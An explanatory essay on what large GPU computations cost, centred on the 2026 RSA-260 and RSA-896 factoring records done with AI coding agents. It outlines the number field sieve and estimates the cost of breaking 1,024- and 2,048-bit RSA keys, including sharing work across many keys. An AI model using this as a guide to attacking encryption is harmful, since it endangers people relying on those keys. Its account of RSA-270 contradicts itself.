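# Does the cost of GPU computing limit who can run very large computations?

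## What does the price of a large computation consist of?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw three-dimensional graphics, but companies and scientists now also use them to train AI models, simulate the climate, search for giant prime numbers and break encryption keys. The largest of these jobs can occupy thousands of GPUs for days or months. GPUs are expensive and sometimes hard to get, so their cost has some effect on who can run such jobs. The size of that effect depends on what the cost includes and how a person obtains the GPUs.

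The main processor of an ordinary computer is a central processing unit (CPU). NVIDIA's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the chipmaker's programming guide, explains that a GPU does far more computation in total than a CPU for a similar price and amount of power. A CPU runs a few tens of threads (series of operations that run one after another) at once and finishes each quickly, while a GPU runs thousands at once, each more slowly. More of a GPU's transistors do arithmetic, because fewer are used for the caches (small stores of nearby data) and control circuits that help a CPU run a single thread quickly.

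GPUs work well for computations that split into thousands of similar small pieces. If each step has to wait for the one before it, they are close to useless, and their price hardly matters. Owens, an engineer at the University of California, Davis, explained this to students with a question from the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray, who asked whether one would rather plough a field with two strong oxen or 1,024 chickens. The chickens stand for a GPU's many small processors. Even for suitable work, someone has to write the program so that it splits. NVIDIA made that easier in 2006 with CUDA, a system for running general calculations on its chips, but it remains a skilled job.

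### Measuring the work

A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, and a GPU-year is 8,760 GPU-hours. To find the GPU-hours a computation used, multiply the number of GPUs by the hours they ran. *Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (2026), a machine-learning study of Chinese script, calculates that two GPUs running for 18 hours use 36 GPU-hours, and that five such runs use 180.

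A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one GPU, so the amount of computing it represents depends on which GPU was used. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which describes a project that trained models on microscope images, adds up hours from six NVIDIA GPU models of different generations and speeds. The total is a fair record of how long the project used GPUs, but one of those hours could include much more computing than another.

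Computation on CPUs is usually measured in core-years. A CPU contains several cores, each able to run its own work, and a core-year is one core working for one year. Because cores differ in speed, *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) bases its unit on a single product, a 16-core Intel Xeon Gold 6130 running at 2.10 GHz. It reports that factoring RSA-240, a 795-bit number, took about 1,000 of these core-years. Core-years can't be converted into GPU-years at a fixed rate, because the rate depends on both chips and on how well the program suits each.

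A more direct measure of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The number of FLOP is the size of a job, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the speed of a machine. The size of a language model's training run can be estimated in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text), plus a smaller term that grows with the length of the text. Factoring is mostly arithmetic on whole numbers, so core-years or GPU-years measure it better than FLOP.

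Manufacturers quote a peak speed for each chip, and real programs fall well short of it. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a program achieves. For AI training the standard version is model FLOP utilisation, for which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) gives this formula:

utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second

The share of peak FLOP/s achieved in practice varies widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming above 40% in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for the main training of an AI model on NVIDIA's B300, a chip with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, or 18% including the slow warm-up after each restart. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured 1.43% for a recommendation system, a kind of model in which the part that does dense arithmetic is small.

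A low figure often means that the chip is waiting for data from memory, not that it is idle. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* reports that a GPU in this state can look busy on ordinary monitoring tools while doing less useful arithmetic. The customer still pays for the time the chip spends waiting.

### From operations to a bill

Two formulas connect these units to money:

GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

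cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour + storage + networking + failed runs + staff

Suppose a simulation needs 9 × 10²¹ FLOP and runs on GPUs with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, of which the program achieves a quarter. Each GPU then performs 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so the job takes 10,000 GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour costs $2, the total is $20,000. A better programmer who doubled the utilisation would halve that cost, and a worse one could easily double it.

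The $20,000 pays only for the run that worked. Say that trial runs and crashes use another 5,000 GPU-hours, storage and data transfer come to $1,000, and one engineer spends a month on the project at a cost of $10,000:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| The successful run (10,000 GPU-hours) | $20,000 |
| Trial and failed runs (5,000 GPU-hours) | $10,000 |
| Storage and networking | $1,000 |
| Staff | $10,000 |
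| Total | $41,000 |

Few projects publish enough detail to tell whether it is realistic for the successful run to be only about half the total, but some small ones do. *BELDE* (2026), which tested AI models that map land cover from satellite images, used 1,077 GPU-hours, including 544 for design and trial runs before the final experiments. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* reports 17,506 GPU-hours for training, about a tenth of it in runs that crashed or failed, and at least 5,585 more for making predictions with the trained models.

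*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of how to train models to recognise unsafe prompts, reports a rental bill of $88.60 for 109 GPU-hours on RTX 4090s, a GPU sold mainly for gaming. The bill includes setup and downloads and works out to about 81 cents an hour. The main experiment used 45 of those hours. None of these totals includes anyone's salary. All three projects are also tiny compared with a climate simulation or a large factoring run, and a team paying by the hour for a thousand GPUs has more reason to do its trials at small scale first. Still, an estimate that covers only the final run is probably too low, perhaps by a factor of two.

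### Buying speed

The time that passes on the clock, or wall-clock time, follows from the same quantities:

wall-clock time = GPU-hours ÷ number of GPUs

The invented simulation needs 10,000 GPU-hours, which takes about six weeks on ten GPUs, four days on a hundred, or ten hours on a thousand. At a flat hourly price, the run costs $20,000 in every case. *A View of Cloud Computing*, a 2010 article from the early years of the rental business, calls this "cost associativity", meaning that a thousand machines for an hour cost the same as one machine for a thousand hours. This matters a good deal for who can run large computations, because a renter can use a thousand GPUs overnight and then return them. A buyer would have to either wait six weeks with ten GPUs or buy a thousand and find another use for them after the run.

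The average number of processors used in a computation can be estimated by dividing the published computing time by the elapsed time. Boudot and colleagues spent about 76 core-years on the first stage of factoring RSA-240 and finished it in 12 days, so they used about 2,300 cores on average. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced the factors of an 896-bit number, found with the help of the AI model Claude. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 GPUs.

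The formula holds only if a thousand GPUs do exactly a hundred times the work of ten, and for many programs they do not.

### Work that splits and work that does not

Some computations split into pieces that can run independently. In a search for primes, for example, one machine can test a candidate without needing results from the others. AWS's *Loosely Coupled Scenarios*, part of a guide from Amazon's cloud business, lists genomics, image processing and simulations built from many random trials as further examples. If a machine fails, another can redo its piece later while the rest keep running. The machines can be of different types and in different buildings, and the speed of the network between them hardly matters.

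Weather prediction is tightly coupled. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into cells and advances them all together in small time steps, and what happens in a cell depends on its neighbours. The machines therefore have to exchange results at every step, and the slowest link delays them all. According to AWS's *Tightly coupled scenarios*, such work needs fast networking and machines of the same type, and the failure of one machine usually makes the whole calculation fail. The usual protection is to save checkpoints, copies of the program's state from which it can restart.

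Training a large AI model across many GPUs is also coupled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates the overhead of passing data between 64 GPUs at 10–15% under one common way of splitting a model. It also says that on a cluster of 512 GPUs, scattering a job across whichever machines are free can make it two to three times slower. Because GPUs are billed even while they wait, a run that takes three times as long costs three times as much. Adding GPUs to finish coupled work sooner therefore tends to raise its total cost, and a thousand GPUs scattered around the world are no substitute for a thousand in one well-connected cluster.

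Cloud providers also charge a lower hourly price for temporarily unused machines, called spot capacity, on condition that they can take them back at short notice. *GFS* (2025), a study of how to schedule work on GPU clusters, puts the usual discount for GPUs at 60–90%. *Using EC2 Spot for the PrimeGrid Compositorial Prime Search* (2025) reports that spot machines on Amazon's EC2 rental service cost up to 90% less, and that customers get two minutes' warning before losing one. These interruptions do little harm to a prime search, because the program saves its progress often.

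Suppose instead that a customer rents a thousand spot machines, each with a 1% chance of being withdrawn on a given day. About ten are lost every day. An independent search loses around 1% of its machines and continues, while a coupled simulation stops around ten times, and each time all thousand machines go back to the last checkpoint. AWS, which sells spot machines, advertises tools that automatically save the state of existing scientific programs, so that even long-running ones can use these machines with little disruption. Frequent checkpoints take time, but a customer with coupled work who can wait has some access to the discount.

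Many projects contain both kinds of work. In the number field sieve, the fastest known general method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, the longest stage is a search for pairs of numbers with a special property, and separate machines can search separate ranges. The second most expensive stage solves a very large system of equations, and machines that share this work have to keep exchanging data. Someone trying to factor a large number can therefore do most of the work on scattered machines but may still be unable to finish without a suitable cluster.

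### Getting the machines

A person or an institution can buy GPUs, paying for them in advance and then for electricity, the building and repairs, whether or not the chips are busy. They can also rent machines by the hour from a cloud provider. If they work inside an organisation that has already bought or leased machines for its own purposes, the relevant figure may be the marginal cost, the extra expense of running one more computation on those machines.

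Money is only one of the things that can stop people from running a large computation, but it can stop them from running even fairly small ones. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an attempt to reproduce a published AI result, used four training runs on a rented GPU, which cost about $24 in total. The original code called for runs ten times as long, which would have cost about $60 each at the same rate, and the paper describes one such run as "outside our means".

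A research group that can afford a thousand linked GPUs may still be unable to rent them when it needs them. *A View of Cloud Computing* listed the appearance of infinite capacity on demand among the cloud's defining features, but it was describing ordinary servers, and a company that rents out machines by the hour can run out of them.

A team needs skill to use the GPU-hours it pays for. If it can't reach a decent utilisation, it has to buy more GPU-hours to get the same result. Software can now provide some of that skill. According to Eisele, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring programs to GPUs.

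The remaining limit is permission. An employer decides what its staff may run on the company's machines, a cloud provider can refuse a customer, and a government can forbid a sale or require the provider to establish who the customer is (a know-your-customer check). Cheaper GPUs would help people who lack only money, but not people who lack permission. They could also make GPUs harder to get, because more buyers would want the same machines.

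## What did the factoring records of 2026 cost?

Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes the AI programming agent Devin, factored RSA-260. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic finished factoring a slightly larger number, RSA-896, which took about 30 GPU-years. At market prices, the GPU time would have cost about $400,000 for Lu's run and perhaps $900,000 for Weis's. Nobody paid that much, because both runs used GPUs that would otherwise have been idle.

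### Why people factor these numbers

RSA is one of the most common methods of encryption. To make an RSA key, a computer picks two large prime numbers and multiplies them. The owner publishes the product, N, and anyone can use it to encrypt a message. Decrypting the message takes a private key, which is easy to calculate from the two primes. A computer can multiply two 130-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. An attacker who factors N can read whatever people encrypted with it.

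In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of such products and invited people to factor them, offering prizes of up to $200,000, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. The company ended the contest in 2007, but researchers kept working through the list. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team behind two of the records, explained in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that they did so because the people who recommend key sizes need up-to-date evidence of what an attacker could do. Current practice is to use keys of at least 2,048 bits, much longer than any number yet factored from the list.

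Some RSA numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*), so it is larger than RSA-768, which has 768 bits and 232 digits. RSA-896 has 896 bits and 270 digits.

Weis published both 135-digit factors of RSA-896. Anyone can multiply them together to check the factorisation, so the result is certain even though the details of the computation are sparse.

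### How the number field sieve works

The number field sieve factors N by finding two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. Then N divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). If N divides neither bracket, each has some of N's prime factors, and the greatest common divisor of x − y and N is a factor of N other than 1 and N.

For N = 1,817, the square of 43 is 1,849, which leaves a remainder of 32, or 2⁵, when divided by N. The square of 47 is 2,209, which leaves 392, or 2³ × 7². Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 2⁸ × 7², or 112². The product of 43 and 47 is 2,021, which leaves 204. So 204² and 112² leave the same remainder, and the greatest common divisor of 204 − 112 = 92 and 1,817 is 23, which gives 1,817 = 23 × 79.

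Factoring a 260-digit number with the same trick takes billions of these partial results, and most of the difficulty is in finding remainders that break down into small primes. The number field sieve makes them easier to find by keeping the numbers smaller. It uses two polynomials (expressions such as x³ + 2x + 5) that both become multiples of N at the same value of x. Each pair of whole numbers, a and b, gives one value from each polynomial. If both values break down into small primes, the pair is useful and is called a relation. The method is named after the number field, an enlarged number system in which part of the arithmetic takes place.

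The first step is polynomial selection. Polynomials that produce smaller values can save a lot of work later, because smaller values are more likely to factor into small primes. The program scores a huge number of candidates. Each score is independent of the others, so the machines exchange almost no data.

Sieving, the second step, finds the relations. The values divisible by a given prime occur at regular intervals, so the program can step along those intervals and add a little to a running total at each position. It then examines only the positions with high totals. Dividing every value by every small prime would take far too long. To share out the work, record-setting teams use lattice sieving, in which each job covers only the pairs whose value is divisible by one chosen prime. Machines can finish their jobs independently, but the same pair can turn up in several jobs. Lu's run collected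 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak summary of the technical account that Lu published on 9 September.

In the next step, filtering, a program collects all the relations, removes duplicates, drops any relation containing a prime that appears in no other, and merges many of the rest. This takes a lot of memory and storage but comparatively little arithmetic, and Lu did it on CPUs.

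The fourth step, linear algebra, finds which relations to multiply together. The program builds a table (a matrix) with a row for each relation or merged group and a column for each prime, and enters a 1 wherever the prime occurs an odd number of times. It then looks for sets of rows in which every column adds up to an even number, because the product of those relations is a square. In the example above, the relations for 43 and 47 have the same row, with an odd power of 2 and an even power of 7, so their product is a square.

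Lu's matrix had about 656 million rows and 98.4 billion non-zero entries. Recording the position of each entry in four bytes would take almost 400 gigabytes, so without heavy compression the matrix has to be spread over several GPUs. The usual method, block Wiedemann, repeatedly multiplies vectors by the matrix. This is the tightly coupled step, because each multiplication needs the result of the one before and the GPUs exchange parts of the vectors every time.

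Smaller numbers don't need a cluster to solve the matrix. *CUDA-MPQS* (Januszewski and Heinrichs, 2026) describes factoring the 512-bit RSA-155 on GPUs with the quadratic sieve, an older method. The matrix had about 17 million rows, and a single NVIDIA H100 solved it.

The last step, the square root, turns each solution into an x and a y and calculates the greatest common divisor of x − y and N. Some solutions give only 1 or N, so the program tries several (in the RSA-155 run, 11 of the 24 solutions gave other factors). It can try them separately, though each involves arithmetic on enormous numbers.

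Lu's figures give the GPU time for three of the five steps. The last column prices it at $3.40 per GPU-hour, a rate derived below:

| Step | Kind of work | GPU-days for RSA-260 | Share | Cost at $3.40 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | Independent | 643 | 13% | $52,000 |
| Sieving | Independent | 3,813 | 77% | $311,000 |
| Filtering | Needs all the data together | On CPUs, not counted | – | – |
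| Linear algebra | Tightly coupled | 467 | 9% | $38,000 |
| Square root | Solutions are independent | No separate figure | – | – |
| Total | | 4,923 | | about $402,000 |

About nine tenths of the GPU time therefore went to work that scattered machines could do. Factoring projects distributed such work long before they used GPUs. In 1993 and 1994, some 600 volunteers collected relations for the 129-digit RSA-129 on their own computers and sent them in over the internet. The organisers still needed a supercomputer at Bell Labs for the final stages.

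Someone renting machines for a run like Lu's could use spot capacity for the nine tenths of the work that can run independently. If $3.40 is an undiscounted price and spot machines are 60% cheaper, the low end of the usual discount, the total falls to a little over $180,000. Of that, $38,000 would pay for a cluster with fast connections to do the remaining tenth, which a hundred GPUs could finish in about five days if they spent little time communicating.

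### The records since 2009

| Number | Size | Date | Hardware | Effort | Who |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 bits, 232 digits | December 2009 | CPUs | About 2,000 core-years | Kleinjung and 12 others |
| RSA-240 | 795 bits, 240 digits | December 2019 | CPUs | About 1,000 core-years | Boudot, Gaudry and four others |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits, 250 digits | Early 2020 | CPUs | About 2,700 core-years | The RSA-240 team |
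| RSA-260 | 862 bits, 260 digits | 3 September 2026 | NVIDIA B200, GB200 and GB300 GPUs | About 4,900 GPU-days (13.5 GPU-years) | Lu, with Devin |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits, 270 digits | 19 September 2026 | Up to 2,048 GPUs, model not stated | About 30 GPU-years | Weis, with Claude |

The amount of computing in a core-year varies across the table. Scientific American gives the RSA-768 figure for a 2.2 GHz core of the kind used in 2009. RSA-240 is a larger number, but factoring it a decade later took half as many core-years, presumably because both the cores and the software had improved.

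The totals also differ in what they leave out. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), an announcement on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, divides the 2,700 core-years into 2,450 for sieving and 250 for the matrix, so the total must exclude polynomial selection. The same omission probably explains why people often quote 900 core-years for RSA-240 instead of 1,000, since polynomial selection took about 76 core-years.

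Factoring RSA-250 used tens of thousands of machines around the world for a few months. Lu's main computation took about two weeks and used the equivalent of roughly 350 GPUs running continuously.

Theory gives a rough way to compare numbers of different sizes. The running time of the number field sieve grows approximately in proportion to

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the range of these records, ten more digits multiply the work by about 2.6. RSA-260 should therefore have needed around 6,400 core-years of sieving with the RSA-250 team's software and processors. Lu's sieving took 10.4 GPU-years, so each of Lu's GPUs did the work of around 600 of those older cores. This is only a rough comparison, since the formula is approximate and the processor in question, an Intel Xeon Gold 6130, was already a few years old in 2020.

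### What Lu's run would have cost to rent

kjfriedo reports Lu's estimate as about $414,000. Lu also gives it in round figures, as about 4,900 GPU-days or $400,000 at current market prices. The hourly price follows from those:

$400,000 ÷ (4,900 × 24 hours) = about $3.40 per GPU-hour

The more exact figures give $3.50. Either way, the estimate covers only GPU-hours, not the CPUs that did the filtering, the fees for the AI agents, or Lu's salary. It may also leave out GPU time spent on testing and tuning, which can be a large part of a project that rewrites its own software along the way. Someone starting from scratch with $400,000 would probably run out of money before finishing.

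Lu describes the machines as spare or fragmented capacity with no other use and puts the marginal cost at zero, although a busy GPU draws more power than an idle one. Zero and about $400,000 can both be right, because a person with no GPUs would need the larger sum, while Lu needed permission to use machines that someone had already paid for.

Lu also estimates that the new software made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known methods. The comparison above gives the same ratio if a core-hour costs around 5.5 cents. At two cents, sieving on GPUs would be three to four times cheaper. Lu may well have used a different baseline, so ten is best treated as a rough figure. It also combines the effects of better chips and better code.

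### RSA-896 and the uncertain case of RSA-270

Much less is public about the second record. Eisele reports that it took ten days and 30 GPU-years. Januszewski and Heinrichs give a maximum of 2,048 GPUs and note that Weis did not disclose how the time was divided between the steps. Neither these two accounts nor Weis's announcement names the GPU model.

Thirty GPU-years is 262,800 GPU-hours, so at Lu's price of $3.40 per GPU-hour the run would cost about $0.9 million. This estimate is weaker than the one for RSA-260 because Lu's price is for NVIDIA's recent B200 family. If Weis used older GPUs, each hour would have cost less but also provided less computation.

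The amount of work looks plausible. RSA-896 took about 2.2 times as many GPU-years as RSA-260, while the formula predicts 2.6 times as much work. Better code, faster chips or the rounding in "about 30" could explain the difference.

The job used roughly 1,100 GPUs on average, about half of the maximum. That would fit a job whose size varied with the number of free machines, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, confirms that it ran on idle GPUs. The linear algebra may also have used fewer GPUs than the sieving, because it gains less from each extra machine.

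A third number, RSA-270, may also have been factored in 2026. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the safety of RSA keys, lists this 895-bit number alongside the other two and attributes all three factorizations to versions of the number field sieve for GPUs. It does not list who factored RSA-270 or when. Januszewski and Heinrichs, writing in October, mention only RSA-260 and RSA-896 as the year's general factoring records.

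The RSA-270 entry could be a mistake, since RSA-896 also has 270 digits and Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes Weis's number simply as "a 270-digit number". Or it could be a real result that got little attention because it came after RSA-896 and broke no record. Without a name, a date or published factors, the entry isn't evidence of what anyone was able to do. If somebody did factor RSA-270, it would have taken almost the same work as RSA-896, which is only one bit longer.

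### What the AI agents contributed

Neither record involved new mathematics. Lu and Weis both used AI agents to help adapt CADO-NFS, the free, open-source program that the RSA-250 team had run on CPUs, to run on GPUs. Lu's version moved the sieving, the linear algebra, the square root and the first part of polynomial selection onto GPUs. kjfriedo reports that the Devin agents helped to write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. An early report in Scientific American said that Lu had seemingly used no AI, though it mentioned conflicting accounts from Devin. Lu's own later account confirms that AI agents helped.

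Adapting such a program to GPUs is hard because they suit regular work, and sieving is irregular. The program makes small additions at positions scattered across a large area of memory, with a different spacing for every prime. Specialists had been moving parts of the process to GPUs for years. Januszewski and Heinrichs list work on GPU linear algebra from 2011, work on one part of sieving from 2014, and a well-known free program that uses GPUs for polynomial selection. But the records of 2019 and 2020 still ran on CPUs, and more than six years passed before a new one.

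Januszewski and Heinrichs, two mathematicians at Paderborn University, also built their quadratic sieve with AI coding agents, and they describe some of what went wrong. Their program stored each running total in a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255. That was enough for the 140-digit RSA-140, where the totals reached about 250. For RSA-155, the totals for the best candidates reached about 277, so they wrapped around to low numbers and the program silently discarded an estimated 98–99.5% of its most valuable relations.

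Another fault left about 40% of one GPU's processing units idle during an important part of the sieving. Ordinary timings did not reveal it, and fixing it cut the sieving time by 17.5%.

Faults like these can waste more money than a good discount saves. The choice of method affects the cost even more. The RSA-155 run took 700.6 GPU-hours, or about $2,400 at Lu's price. Januszewski and Heinrichs report that Lu's number field sieve factored a number of the same length in about 1.2 GPU-days, which would cost about $100. Lu's GPUs were probably newer, but that would explain only a small part of the 24-fold difference.

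The strongest evidence that skill, rather than hardware, was the main limit before 2026 is how quickly the second record followed the first. Weis's ten-day run ended on 19 September, so it must have begun around 9 September, the day Lu published the technical details. Weis therefore probably had working software before seeing how Lu's worked. As of October, Januszewski and Heinrichs knew of no publicly available GPU version of the number field sieve, so Lu and Weis probably adapted CADO-NFS separately. After six years without a record, two GPU versions in one month suggest that the programming had become much easier.

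The size of the teams is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The paper on RSA-768 had thirteen authors and the one on RSA-240 had six, whereas each 2026 record is credited to one person. A paper can have many authors because the project needed people to find machines as well as programmers. Lu and Weis also built on the work of the earlier specialists, who had spent years writing CADO-NFS.

The six-year gap has other explanations. The prizes had ended long before, so nobody had much reason to spend several hundred thousand dollars on the next number in the list. GPUs also became faster and gained memory during the gap, and AI companies acquired very large numbers of them. Lu and Weis had both capable agents and a large supply of idle GPUs, so their results can't separate the effect of the agents from that of the GPUs. A similar record by someone with the same agents and a rented cluster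 would be a better test, but no such case is public.

Lack of skill probably limited organisations that already had GPUs more than the cost of computing did. A company with a thousand idle GPUs in 2024 could have afforded the GPU time for a record, but it would have needed several rare specialists to write the software. In 2026 one engineer with an agent could write it, though the engineer still had to know what to ask for and notice when the output was wrong. Januszewski and Heinrichs, who are experts, checked all of their agents' work by hand.

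For people outside such organisations, the agents removed one obstacle but not the cost of GPUs, although better software reduced that cost too. If someone releases a good GPU version of the number field sieve, others will be able to use it without repeating the programming, and their main remaining obstacle will be getting the machines.

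## What would it cost to break the keys still in use?

Renting the GPUs to factor a 1,024-bit RSA key would cost roughly $27 million at autumn 2026 prices. By the same calculation, factoring a 2,048-bit key would cost more than the world's economic output over two centuries. Both figures are extrapolated from the RSA-896 run and assume that the attacker breaks one key at a time with the number field sieve. An attacker with many targets or a better method might pay much less.

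*Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's account, suggests that keys shorter than the usual 2,048 bits may survive in old certificates and in devices that nobody updates. Longer keys are also due to be phased out, because a large quantum computer could break them. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035 in systems that follow its general standards.

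### The formula and the term it leaves out

With its constant written exactly, the earlier formula for how the running time of the number field sieve grows is

exp((64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The constant (64/9)^(1/3) is about 1.923, so the whole exponent is 56.7 for an 896-bit number and 60.1 for a 1,024-bit number. The difference is 3.4, and e^3.4 is about 30, so the longer key should take about 30 times as much work. The formula can give this ratio between two sizes but not a time in hours, because it doesn't specify how long one "operation" takes on a real machine.

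Mathematicians write the constant as 1.923 + o(1), where o(1) is a quantity that approaches zero as N grows. The theory doesn't give its value for any particular N, and the usual extrapolation drops it. If the term were 0.1 at every size, a 1,024-bit key would be 36 times as hard to break as RSA-896 instead of 30, a small difference. But if it changed by 0.1 between 896 and 2,048 bits, the estimate for the longer key would be wrong by a factor of nearly 70.

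The formula also used to depend on plausible but unproven assumptions about how often the numbers in the sieve break down into small primes. In 2026 Google Research published six AI-generated papers that removed the need for those assumptions. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) says these papers are a likely source of a rumour that AI had broken RSA. It cites Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency-wallet company Ledger, who pointed out that the papers prove the running time of the existing method and do not give a faster one.

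The factoring records offer two checks. Between RSA-240 and RSA-250 the formula predicts 2.7 times as much work, and the reported effort rose from about 900 core-years to 2,700, or 3 times. The other check is the rise of about 2.2 times from RSA-260 to RSA-896, against a prediction of 2.6. The earlier pair is the fairer test, because one team did both runs and counted the same kind of core. (Lu also factored the 895-bit RSA-270 in November 2026, according to the list of records in *Is RSA broken?*, which marks the factors as verified. That settles the doubt about RSA-270, but without a computing time it can't serve as a third check.)

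Both predictions, each over a step of 34 bits, were within about 15% of the reported effort. Going from 896 to 1,024 bits is nearly four such steps. If every step were wrong by 15% in the same direction, the total would be off by a factor of 1.7, so the $27 million cost could really be anywhere from $16 million to $46 million, before allowing for costs that the formula ignores.

### The bill for longer keys

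At Lu's price of $3.40 per GPU-hour, a GPU-year costs just under $30,000. *Is RSA broken?* gives the ratios in the second column below, and multiplying them by Weis's 30 GPU-years gives the rest:

| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years | Cost at $3.40 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 | $0.9 million |
| 928 bits (RSA-280, the next unfactored challenge number) | 2.4 | 72 | $2.1 million |
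| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 | $27 million |
| 1,536 bits | 3 million | 90 million | $2.7 trillion |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion | $31 quadrillion |

Cheaper GPUs would do little to help someone break a 2,048-bit key. Even if GPUs cost a thousandth of what they do now, breaking the key would still cost $31 trillion. Ten million GPUs would take about 100,000 years to do it.

At 1,024 bits, discounts on GPU time matter. If nine tenths of the work ran on spot machines at a 60% discount, the bill would fall to about $12 million, if anyone had that many spare GPUs to rent out. But staff, trial runs and failures could double the bill for a team that had to develop its own software.

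### Memory and the matrix

The most serious omission is probably the linear algebra, the step in which GPUs must keep exchanging data. In theory, the number of rows in the matrix grows with the square root of the total work. A 1,024-bit key needs about 78 times as much work as RSA-260, so its matrix should have nearly nine times as many rows as Lu's, or about 6 billion. It should also have around 870 billion non-zero entries, which would fill 3.5 terabytes at four bytes each. About twenty GPUs with 180 gigabytes of memory each could just hold the entries, but would have no memory left for the computation.

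Lu's linear algebra took 467 GPU-days. If it grew in proportion to the rest of the computation, it would take about 100 GPU-years for a 1,024-bit key. But a larger matrix has to be spread over more GPUs, so the data has further to travel. In one theoretical model, the time for each exchange grows with the square root of the number of rows. Nine times as many rows would therefore triple the 100 GPU-years to about 300 and add $6 million to the cost.

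An attacker would have more trouble finding the right machines than paying the extra $6 million. Finishing 300 GPU-years of linear algebra in three months takes 1,200 GPUs in one well-connected cluster. The attacker can shrink the matrix by using fewer primes, but then has to sieve for longer. Filtering is also awkward because there is so much data. Lu collected almost 14 billion relations, and a 1,024-bit run might need 120 billion, which would take up about 12 terabytes at 100 bytes each.

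### Who could afford a 1,024-bit key

According to technews, Weis concluded from the RSA-896 run that many organisations with GPU fleets the size of a data centre could break 1,024-bit keys. Weis also said that the run did not affect 2,048-bit keys in use.

The extrapolation supports this for large fleets. An organisation with 10,000 GPUs would use 9% of a year's capacity. If the GPUs ran nothing else, the job would take a little over five months on 2,048, the most that Weis used at once, and ten months on Weis's average of roughly 1,100. A company with a couple of thousand GPUs could therefore do it, but would need a very good reason. *Is RSA broken?* makes the more cautious claim that 1,024-bit keys are within reach of hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres.

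An outsider with $27 million could, in principle, rent the same capacity. Governments and many large companies have that much, but a provider may not have enough GPUs available, especially if the attacker is in a hurry.

How quickly an attacker must break a key depends on what the key protects. Some systems replace their signing keys every month, and a forged signature is of little use once everyone has stopped trusting the key. Finishing 900 GPU-years of work within that month takes about 11,000 GPUs. An eavesdropper who recorded encrypted messages years ago, however, can take as long as necessary to factor the key, provided that the messages are still worth reading.

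### Sharing the work across many keys

The $27 million covers breaking only one key. An attacker who wants to break many keys of the same length can reuse part of the work, because one of the sieve's two polynomials can be the same for all of them. The attacker searches once for pairs of numbers at which the shared polynomial's value has only small prime factors, then tests only those pairs for each key. Don Coppersmith, an American mathematician, proposed this in 1993 and called it a "factorization factory".

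In theory, Coppersmith's method greatly reduces the work of factoring many keys. The ordinary sieve takes L^1.923 operations per key, where L = exp((ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)). Coppersmith's method takes L^2.006 operations for the preparation and then L^1.638 per key. At 1,024 bits, ignoring the o(1) terms, the preparation takes as much work as about 13 ordinary factorisations, and each key after that takes about a seven-thousandth of the work of one.

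Savings on that scale are unlikely in practice. The factory has to test many numbers individually, which is much slower than sieving, so its o(1) term is larger. It also has to store the results of the preparation, which by the same rough arithmetic come to about 10²² items, more than any organisation could keep. A later method, the batch number field sieve, avoids most of the storage by testing each good pair against all the keys at once and then discarding it. Every key still needs its own matrix. The attacker can keep the matrices small by using fewer primes, which makes the search longer, but all the keys share that search.

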